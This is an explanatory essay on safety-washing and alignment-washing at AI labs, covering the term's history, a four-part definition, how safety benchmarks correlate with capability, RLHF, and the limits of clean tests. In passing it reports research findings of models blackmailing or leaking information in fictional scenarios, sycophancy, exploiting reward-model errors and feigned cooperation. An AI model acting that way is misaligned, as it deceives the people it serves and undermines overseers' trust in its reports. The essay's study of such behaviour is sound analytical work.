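# Telling safety-washing and alignment-washing from real alignment progress in AI labs

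## What safety-washing and alignment-washing mean

Safety-washing is presenting a company, product or piece of research as doing more for the safety of artificial intelligence than it does. Alignment-washing is the same practice applied to alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Critics use both terms mostly to accuse the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies employ safety teams, publish safety research and often report that a new model behaves better than the one before it. Critics respond that much of this is ordinary product improvement or public relations labeled as safety work. The dispute is hard to settle partly because a single sentence about alignment can mean quite different things.

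### Three readings of one claim

Suppose a company announces that its new model is its "best aligned yet". Real announcements come close to this. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Alignment Risk Update* that Claude Mythos Preview "appears to be the best-aligned model that we have released to date". In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a forum post, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, that called it "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". A week later, OpenAI used nearly the same words in *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page that sells the model to businesses.

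A reader may take such a sentence as a report on behaviour, meaning that the new model does fewer unwanted things than the old one in the company's own tests. The evidence for that reading is in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, covers biological weapons, hacking, bias, child safety and the model's conduct as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer by itself. It also includes unfavourable results. In the agent tests, which Anthropic ran without the extra safeguards it applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison.

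OpenAI's phrase belongs mainly under this reading, since the forum post ties "most aligned" to "substantial improvements in understanding user intent". In this sense, alignment is close to capability, meaning how well a system can perform tasks, whatever people use it for. A model that understands requests better is more useful and, in one sense, better aligned, but understanding what someone wants is different from pursuing it. Anthropic separates the two in its risk report by assessing both how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the company's monitoring and security. Better alignment makes an attempt less likely, but greater capability can make it more likely to succeed. Anthropic could therefore call Mythos Preview its best-aligned model and, on the same page, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".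 The model was more capable than its predecessors, and people used it with less supervision.

A more ambitious reading is that the technique that made the new model behave well will keep working on much stronger models. The most familiar such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text. They ask people to choose the better of two answers from it, many times over, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Then they repeatedly adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The resulting model gives answers that people tend to like. But people can only rate what they are able to judge, and they also like cleverer answers, which is one reason why some safety scores rise with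 capability alone.

A technique that does well on today's tests may not work on systems whose work nobody can check, and companies do not always claim that it will. Anthropic's risk report lists errors that the company found in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. In the same summary where it claims that the model behaves better, Anthropic judges these errors tolerable at this level of capability but concedes that they reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

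The last reading is that the company would hold the model back if it were not aligned. Companies write such commitments into a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, separates models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons from models that could help make new ones. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below that threshold and kept its expanded biological safeguards on. OpenAI made the broader claim in October 2026, when Mint reported on a resignation from its safety staff in *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI said in a statement, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". No test score can support that claim, because it is about what managers do under pressure, and the evidence for it is their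 record.

A company can be right about how its models behave but wrong, or silent, about its alignment technique and its own conduct. Much of what critics call washing consists of treating evidence that a model behaves better as evidence that the technique will last or that the company is careful.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The vocabulary comes from environmental politics. Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, credit the word "greenwashing" to the biologist Jay Westerveld, who used it in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake and saved on laundry costs as a result. (Some popular accounts date the term to the 1960s.) By the late 2010s, critics of the technology industry had adapted it into "ethics washing", meaning the use of principles, guidelines and ethics boards to look responsible. They usually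 alleged a motive as well. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Seele and Schultz quote, wrote in 2019 that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time" and so puts off regulation. The same year, the philosopher Luciano Floridi more exactly defined what he called ethics bluewashing as making unsubstantiated or misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, in order to "appear more digitally ethical than one is". Seele and Schultz propose "machinewashing" as the general term and define it as a deliberate strategy by an organisation.

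The best-known statement of the safety version is looser about motive. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) is a short post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. It opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though Scholl notes that these figures come from a book hostile to the company and that he would not be stunned if they were misleading. Turning to the hotel towel signs, he guesses that their net effect on the environment is mildly positive and is sure that some of the people who put them up care about the environment. But he argues that such displays depend partly on costs. Hotels might care less about wasted water if water and power were cheaper, and Chevron might care less about butterflies if environmental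 rules cost it less.

Scholl expected the same in AI as money and attention flowed into the field, and he thought it had already begun. His example was a new company that planned to train language models to use every API in the world (an API is an interface that lets one program operate another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would gather feedback on what people want, and people often want AI systems that can act in the world more easily. He guessed that the project did more harm than good to safety, but admitted that he knew it only from its website.

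Scholl proposed the word because he thought people notice a thing more easily once it has a name. He may not have been the first to use it. A commenter recalled that "safety-washing" was already well known among people working on AI ethics in 2018. Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google beforehand and seen little, and the commenter explained that the conversations had mostly been on Twitter and perhaps Slack. This is one person's undocumented memory, but it is quite plausible, since "ethics-washing" was in print by 2018 and "safety-washing" is a small change from it.

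In January 2023 Lizka Vaintrob published a similar post on the Effective Altruism Forum, having found Scholl's only after drafting her own. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, defines the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not so. She lists what a company might do to that end:

- pick whichever approach to safety is most convenient and concentrate on it;
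- talk about "safety" while meaning other things the public wants from AI, such as freedom from bias or hateful language;
- start or enlarge a safety team and feature it in the media, without giving it much power;
- promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

The last item fits badly with the others, because a company that ridicules safety concerns is trying to reduce the demand for safety, not exaggerating how much it provides. Vaintrob's account of the damage is more useful than her definition. She says outsiders lose track of what matters, well-meaning people work for or invest in projects they would otherwise avoid, and everyone prepares less than they should. The company also loses its reason to improve, since it already has the approval that real improvement would have earned.

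Researchers soon adopted the term "safety-washing", and their definitions gradually stopped requiring anyone to mislead. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) still describe organisations misrepresenting gains in capability as gains in safety. In *Safetywashing*, a statistical study of safety benchmarks, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) require only that people mistake a technique for "safety research" when it helps safety no more than it helps everything else. *Safety Washing* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces the term afresh to mean the systematic overestimation of a language model's safety by current tests.

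"Alignment-washing" is a rarer term than "safetywashing" and has no settled definition. Most writers use "safetywashing" for both, and Scholl writes of people who portray their projects as more "alignment-friendly" than they are. The narrower term is still useful because "alignment" has a wider range of meanings than "safety". Ren and colleagues describe alignment as how well AI systems follow their operators' goals, and note that the common tests of it measure helpfulness or instruction-following. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a later forum post, describes a range from a more robust version of training a model to follow instructions to a system "optimizing for the true moral law itself". A company can make progress on the first and let its audience think of the second. A commenter on Scholl's post similarly called "alignment" a slippery word for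 something that can improve without clearly reducing the risk of catastrophe.

### A definition in four parts

These uses differ on whether washing requires someone to be at fault, and few would help anyone distinguish it from an honest mistake. A definition that can make that distinction needs four parts.

1. *A claim.* Someone says or displays something that bears on safety. It may be a slogan, a test score, the name of a team, or a summary with something missing.
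2. *A belief.* The claim leads its intended audience to think that a product, technique or company does a certain amount for safety.
3. *A fact.* The product, technique or company does less than that.
4. *Responsibility.* The speaker intended the gap, or knew of it and left it open, or would have seen it by taking the care that someone in that position owes.

Lying differs from washing in the first two parts. A liar says something he believes is false, but washing can rely entirely on true statements that lead the audience to conclude more than the facts support. Chevron, for example, does own a butterfly preserve. A company that invented test results to look safer would be both lying and washing, but accusations of washing seldom involve fabrication.

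Honest error lacks the fourth part. A laboratory may test a model carefully, report that it is safe and turn out to be wrong for a reason nobody could have foreseen. It then matters whether the laboratory updates its claim. In April 2026 Anthropic put the risk from Mythos Preview at "very low". The later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had left Anthropic less certain. Whether or not the April rating was a mistake, the company changed its claim when its evidence changed. If it had kept reporting "very low" despite the new evidence, that claim would have begun to count as washing.

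When praise is vague, as when a chief executive says his company cares deeply about safety, most listeners form no definite belief that could be checked against the facts. "The most intelligent and aligned model in the world" is harder to classify. A business customer may take it as puffery, like "the world's best coffee", while a legislator may take it as a measurement of every company's models on an agreed scale, though no such scale exists. The definition refers to the audience the speaker has in mind because the same sentence can be puffery to one audience and misleading to another.

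Publicizing a small benefit is washing only when the benefit is made to seem larger than it is. A hotel sign that accurately tells guests how much water they would save by reusing towels is not greenwashing, even if the amount is small. It becomes greenwashing when the hotel lets the sign represent its whole treatment of the environment. Similarly, a modest improvement in how a chatbot handles dangerous questions is worth having and announcing, as long as the announcement does not exaggerate it.

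The third part of the definition is the most open to dispute. Under Vaintrob's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that carbon emissions can be looked up, whereas nobody knows the right approach to AI safety. The commenter argued that making a model free of bias and hatred today might well be a step towards a harmless one later, and that the term would then become a "bludgeon" against anyone who favours a different approach. Vaintrob agreed that this was a good point, but doubted that the right answers on climate or food are as well known as the objection implies. She also distinguished three kinds of people whom the objection treats alike: those who work on sexist outputs to learn how to control more dangerous systems, those who simply think sexism is important, and those who find the larger problem too hard, do the easier thing and call it safety.

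The objection is partly right. Calling a whole research programme safety-washing because one expects it to fail is only an insulting way to disagree with it. But many accusations do not depend on knowing which approach is right. If a company's own report limits a finding to present models, and its advertising lets customers believe that the finding covers future ones, the report is enough to show that the belief is unsupported. Others can check an accusation that identifies the claim, the belief it is likely to produce and the fact that contradicts that belief.

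### Sincere people, true results and ignored teams

The commenter who raised the objection also described a researcher who has studied AI risk and concluded that misaligned systems could do serious damage, including a significant number of deaths, but who finds the arguments for human extinction flimsy. He has his team work on the dangers of existing systems and says that they work on AI safety. His statement is true, and by the four-part definition he is not washing. Suppose his employer, when asked what it is doing about the risk of catastrophe, points to his team. The employer has then led people to believe it is doing more about that risk than it is, though the researcher's work and honesty have not changed. The term applies to claims and the people who make them, so research does not become washing because someone else advertises it.

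People can also safety-wash sincerely. In a footnote, Vaintrob passes on a rough classification from a Forbes article about AI ethics: some people wash out of ignorance, some from good motives that slipped, some by stretching the truth and some by lying brazenly. Only the last two kinds require people to know what they are doing. A commenter on Scholl's post described the milder kinds from his own experience. He had left a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament, and came to think that he had been aiming at something that looked like contributing to AI safety, with little idea of how the work would make any system safer. Most of the people he met in the field seemed to him to be making similar errors. Scholl agreed, and thought the mistake was easier to make in AI than elsewhere, because people conclude that building more capable systems must help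 with safety when the head of the organisation speaks warmly of safety. Another commenter suggested that safetywashing helps some capability researchers live with their own doubts. If so, a company's staff may be the first to believe its inflated claim, and may then repeat it in good faith. Anyone whose job was to ask whether the claim is true, and who never asked, is still responsible for it.

A company can mislead people with true statements by emphasising the favourable ones. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, as reproduced in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, calls it the company's best-aligned model "by a significant margin" and two sentences later states that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model Anthropic had released. Together, the two statements give a fair picture. An advertisement with only the first would be true but would leave most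 readers believing roughly the opposite of the second. One definition of greenwashing collected by Seele and Schultz describes the same pattern, in which firms disproportionately reveal benign indicators to obscure a less impressive overall performance. This works in AI partly because the documents are long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic card, says that card runs to more than 200 pages, and far more people will read a slogan than the card. Publishing a full and honest card is therefore only a partial defence of a company's headlines.

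In the remaining case, a team does sound research and reports it accurately, but its company ignores the work. If the company never mentions the team in public, it may be reckless, but it is not washing, because it has made no claim. If it presents the team as evidence of its caution, people will naturally assume that the team's findings affect what the company releases and when. Whether this is washing depends on whether the findings do have that effect, which readers can't learn from the team's papers.

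David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which Mint reported, shows how hard it is to judge such a case from outside. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". OpenAI replied that it was working with more external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Robinson's account is evidence that a person can write safety reports sincerely for a company he comes to think careless. It does not establish that OpenAI disregarded what the reports contained, and people who follow the company disagree about its motives. Robinson could be right about the culture even if the reports were entirely accurate, and someone who read only the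 reports would have no way to tell.

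## Telling safety progress from capability progress

Companies usually make a model more capable and apply new safety techniques to it in the same release. Either change could make the model behave better, so an accurate report of better behavior doesn't establish the cause. Differential safety progress is a gain in a safety property beyond what greater capability alone would have brought.

Suppose a company's score on a safety test rises from 70 to 80, and the company credits a new training method. Suppose also that scores for earlier models, trained without the method, rose steadily as the models became more capable. If that trend predicts a score of 79 for a model as capable as the new one, the method accounts for about one point of the ten-point gain, but if it predicts 71, the method accounts for about nine. Readers can't tell which is true from the company's two scores alone.

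The first test of any claimed advance is a rough version of this comparison, checking whether a larger model without the technique would have scored as well. If so, the company has announced as safety work a gain it would have got by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues point out that this confusion rarely arises elsewhere in computing, where people can readily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. Capability and safety are harder to separate in language models because a better understanding of requests can improve both.

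### Measuring the overlap

To find out how closely safety tests track capability, Ren and colleagues first needed a single measure of capability. They made a table of scores for 26 chat models (rows) on 12 ordinary benchmarks (columns), which covered school mathematics, medical exam questions, common-sense reasoning and similar skills. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

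They then computed the table's first principal component, the weighted combination of the 12 columns that varies most across the models. Model i's capability score is the sum of w_j × B_ij over all 12 benchmarks, where B_ij is the model's rescaled score on benchmark j and w_j is that benchmark's weight. This score captured 70.8% of the variance in the table, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct.

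Finally, they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scale where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety and capability scores. This correlation compares only how the two scores rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They also calculated each benchmark's correlation with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the models.

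For comparison, American students' math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
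| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
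| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

GPQA is listed as a safety test because researchers use it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, but a model can raise its score simply by knowing more science. ETHICS likewise rewards a model for recognising what is moral. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test instead measure what a model tends to do, and the more capable models did worse on both. The MACHIAVELLI scores hardly differed between models, however, which a measure based on rank order does not show. The WMDP result is true almost by definition, since the safety score is the model's accuracy on dangerous questions, inverted.

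About half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, was not among them, but it shows how easily a developer can pick the wrong number. It has questions about people in situations where the text does not reveal who did what, so an unbiased model should answer that it cannot tell. A companion set supplies the missing information, which turns the task into reading comprehension. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlate with capability at −37.3%, and scores on the companion set at 76.8%. The BBQ paper clearly presented the companion set as a contrast to the ambiguous questions, yet according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported companion-set results as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Those results were accurate, but they mostly measured reading comprehension.

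### Two calibrated models with different scores

Whether a test measures safety or capability sometimes depends on the formula used to score it. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right on 70% of the questions where it claims to be 70% sure. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to rely on an answer. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better.

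A model that is always 90% sure of its answers and is right 90% of the time has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is wrong. Its Brier score is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model has a much better (lower) score.

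This happens because the Brier score is the sum of two terms. The calibration term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is zero for both models. The refinement term, which in this simple case is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), shrinks as a model gets more questions right. An overconfident model can therefore score better than a calibrated one. If a model is always 90% sure but right only 80% of the time, its calibration term is 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.16. Its total of 0.17 is lower, and so better, than the calibrated model's 0.24.

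Ren and colleagues found the same thing in real models. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The correlation fell to 20.1% when they used only the square root of the score's calibration term. The Brier score is still a fair way to compare two calibration methods on one model, because accuracy stays roughly fixed. But a company that used it to compare this year's model with last year's would mostly be measuring how much more the new model knows.

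### Newer models and newer tests

The latest of the 26 models came out in the first half of 2024, and the main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o. Eight of the models belong to one family, Qwen-1.5, so the 26 are not independent cases. Meanwhile, the field has come to depend more on tests of this kind. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics.

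Several later studies report a weaker link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models acting as agents are inclined to do with dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the comparison, was also among the least safe. The study measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but Ren and colleagues used ratings from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, as a test of *alignment*.

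*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models, including some very recent ones, apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable model by a wide margin but avoided harm barely better than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower. *DeepSight* (2026) reports a decline in models' resistance to being drawn into manipulative behaviour. Models released between May 2024 and January 2025 scored about 30% to 33% on its test of this resistance, while most of those released later in 2025 scored 1% to 5%, before a partial recovery in December.

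Other results look more like the older ones. In *SafeRBench* (2025), models in the DeepSeek and Qwen-3 families became safer as they grew. Past a certain size, though, some became overly helpful and treated harmful questions as if they had a legitimate scientific purpose. *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, also found that larger models gave fewer harmful responses.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the original exercise for agents. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was unsafe. The benchmark's headline score correlated with MMLU results at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16. As with calibration, whether the benchmark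 tracked capability depended on the scoring rule. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge were more inclined to blackmail someone or leak information (knowledge and safety correlated at −0.44), although they were better at ordinary customer-service tasks.

The newer correlations tend to be weaker, for at least two plausible reasons. More of the newer tests examine conduct, which even in 2024 did not improve with capability the way knowledge did. The 2024 panel also included models from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and a link with capability is easier to see across that range than among models that are all fairly good. The available studies do not separate these explanations. Either way, the 2024 percentages should not be quoted as facts about current models, and "safety scores just track capability" is too simple as a general claim.

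Comparing only a handful of leading models can also easily produce strong correlations that mean nothing. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

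### From a correlation to an accusation

A high correlation shows that a company could use a benchmark for safetywashing. It takes more to show that a particular claim is washing.

A property can rise with capability and still matter for safety. A model that gives fewer false answers about drug doses will hurt fewer people, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. They mainly argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that scaling will not fix or will make worse. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but it assumes that the trend will continue, and the reversal in *SafeRBench* is a reason to doubt that. A fix that comes with a larger model also doesn't help people who use the current one.

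A model can also score better on such properties and be more dangerous overall, since a more capable model gives more help to someone who wants to do harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this help directly. One group would attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with ordinary tools such as web search, and a second group would attempt it with the model as well. The measure is the second group's performance divided by the first's. If 10% succeed without the model and 50% with it, the ratio is 5. A company could accurately report that its new model is more truthful than the last while this ratio went up.

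A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either. A test that scored models by tossing a coin would have no correlation with capability. R-Judge is a more realistic example. The share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless has little to do with capability, but a program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score on that measure. The headline score instead favours answering "unsafe". It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, all of which can at least partly tell the two kinds of record apart.

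Most importantly, you can't tell from a correlation across models what any one technique did. Suppose four models of increasing capability score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a safety test, and a technique raises the scores to 60, 70, 80 and 90. The technique improved every model, but their ranking is the same, so the correlation with capability is 100% both before and after. The example also shows why asking whether a larger model would have done as well is only a rough test. The weakest model with the technique scores the same as the next model without it, so a larger model would have done as well, even though the technique adds ten points at any given level of capability.

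Safety work can itself produce a correlation between safety and model size. *Code Red!* raises the possibility that larger models cause less harm because the organisations that can afford to train them can also afford to spend more on alignment. If so, a critic who attributed the correlation to scale alone would be overlooking the effect of alignment work.

A direct way to tell whether a technique improves safety separately from capability is to train the same model with and without it and measure both. Outsiders can seldom do this with a company's best models. Ren and colleagues also doubt that the field would keep to this practice, because later work drifted away from earlier safety metrics that controlled for capability. They prefer benchmarks that a model cannot pass through greater capability alone, and they ask designers of new safety tests to publish the tests' correlation with capability.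 Both would help, but the comparison with and without the technique is still needed when a company credits a specific technique for a safety gain.

### RLHF as the hard case

RLHF is hard to classify because training a model to give people what they want serves both alignment and business. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies then built popular products with it. Critics within the field argue that it mainly made language models sellable and so sped up the race to build stronger ones.

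In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. In his view, the simplest plausible strategy for alignment is to have people judge a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train the model to take the actions they judge well. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties, and perhaps to fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model that had only been pretending to cooperate might do damage too quickly for anyone to correct it. On this account, RLHF is the simplest version of the strategy, and researchers still have to work out the harder versions.

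He also argued that RLHF mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. This baffled a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, since ChatGPT had just become a sensation and, in the commenter's view, RLHF was approximately the only difference between it and GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. The comment gave no calculation for that figure and overstated RLHF's role, because ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model than the original GPT-3 and a free, simple chat page. Still, it is hard to believe that RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT's success, since it made the answers more agreeable and that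 was what appealed to users.

The better defence is that RLHF would have arrived anyway. Another comment in the same discussion argues that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have applied RLHF or something equally good to language models after the success of GPT-3. If that is true, the safety researchers who developed the method early deserve little blame for the race that followed, but also little credit for making chatbots better behaved, because both would have happened without them. A defender who wants to claim the credit without the blame has to show that having the method *early* helped alignment research more than it helped products, and neither side in this exchange measured that.

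The figures from Ren and colleagues allow a rough check of what such training adds, because they tested base models, which have only learned to continue text, as well as chat models. (Chat training usually mixes several methods, so none of this isolates RLHF.) The results differ by property:

- On MT-Bench, some of the best base models beat many chat models, so greater capability could do the work of chat training.
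- Calibration got worse, with an average error 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models.
- Sycophancy rose with capability almost equally in both groups, so chat training can't be the whole cause of that trend, and it did not remove it.
- Among base models, the more capable ones were much more vulnerable to human-written jailbreaks, with a correlation of −79.2%. Among chat models it was only −31.4%.

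Of the results listed, the last is the best sign of differential progress. We would expect it if chat training taught models to refuse and size alone did not. It doesn't prove this, because it compares two groups of models rather than the same models before and after training.

It is therefore not useful to ask whether RLHF as a whole is safety work or capability work. Christiano himself wrote that "we should reject a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. His defence does not justify a company in reporting a better-liked chatbot as an advance in alignment, especially since a model trained too hard to score well on a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

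### The Safety Washing Index

Correlations across dozens of models are evidence about benchmarks, but an auditor usually has to judge one model and the claims about it. The ICML paper *Safety Washing* proposes a Safety Washing Index for audits, a rubric with several criteria and four formal design requirements. The index draws on a list of five mechanisms that lead tests to overstate a model's safety. The paper also offers a probabilistic way to distinguish "structural decoupling" from ordinary distribution shift. In distribution shift, people use a model in situations unlike those in the test, which better test questions could in principle correct. Structural decoupling is presumably the worse case, in which the score no longer tracks the property it stands for because of how the test works.

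According to the paper's abstract, earlier results from other researchers support each of the five mechanisms. That makes it reasonable to look for the mechanisms in an audit, but it does not validate the index. Validation would require at least that two auditors who independently scored the same model reached similar results, and that models with bad scores later behaved worse in use than their safety tests had suggested. The abstract reports neither. It does mention "concrete empirical instantiations", but these may show only that auditors can fill in the rubric, not that it measures the right thing, so for now the index is best treated as a checklist.

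Reducing such a checklist to a single number would also bring back part of the original problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), which reviewed 373 studies and audited the public evidence on ten models, recommends reporting capability, robust behaviour and the openness of a company's governance separately. Results from Wang and colleagues show what a combined score can hide. Of the 18 models that completed three of the agent tests, the small Llama-3.1-8B looked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. AgentHarm's score doesn't count refusals separately, so a model that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. Its two scores average to a middling 0.47, which doesn't show that the model called nearly everything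 unsafe and may have been too weak to do much damage.

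## Good behaviour in tests and good behaviour under strong optimisation

Even a test that measures safety rather than capability covers only the inputs its designers chose. A pass puts an upper limit on how often the model would fail on similar inputs. That is useful to know, and a company that describes the result this way is not exaggerating. But the limit is looser than most people expect, and it stops applying once someone optimises the model well beyond the test conditions.

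### How many failures a clean test can miss

Suppose a company asks a model 10,000 independent questions and sees no failures. If the model fails on each question with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would make the result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 10,000 questions the limit is 0.03%, so the result is compatible with 300 failures in a million uses.

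*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of a safety test at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. A model that passes 1,000 queries without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion uses. To lower that limit to one failure in a billion, a company would need three billion queries without a failure. The queries would also have to be independent, since testing 10,000 rewordings of one question reveals little more than testing the question once.

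Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a small test. They estimate the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, instead of recording whether it did so once. Many queries that look harmless have a small chance of producing one, and the highest of these chances grows in a regular way as the number of queries rises. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Jones and colleagues assume that it will keep shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is about 1.7%.

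When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method extends a test to many more queries, but it assumes that they come from the same distribution as the test queries. The misuse experiments also left out attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's replies. Optimisation creates a difference between the test and real use because it favours unusual cases over typical ones, and more data of the same kind can't correct for that difference.

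### Goodhart's law

Strong optimisation is search or training that pushes a measured target far beyond the range in which anyone checked the measure. So picking the best of 1,000 answers is strong optimisation if people checked the measure on 50 examples, but mild if they checked it on a million. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, similarly contrasts typical outputs with those that come from "optimizing too hard".

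Goodhart's law describes what tends to go wrong: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is the better-known version of a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

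We can see the mechanism by writing the measure as the true goal plus an error. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model scores each answer with an independent error of the same size. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will on average score about 3.5 above the mean, but only half of that is quality and the rest is favourable error. The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers will on average score about 5.4 above the mean, of which 2.7 is quality. Selecting harder also selects for more error, so the score overstates quality by more. Quality still rises, so in this case the extra optimisation is inefficient but does no harm.

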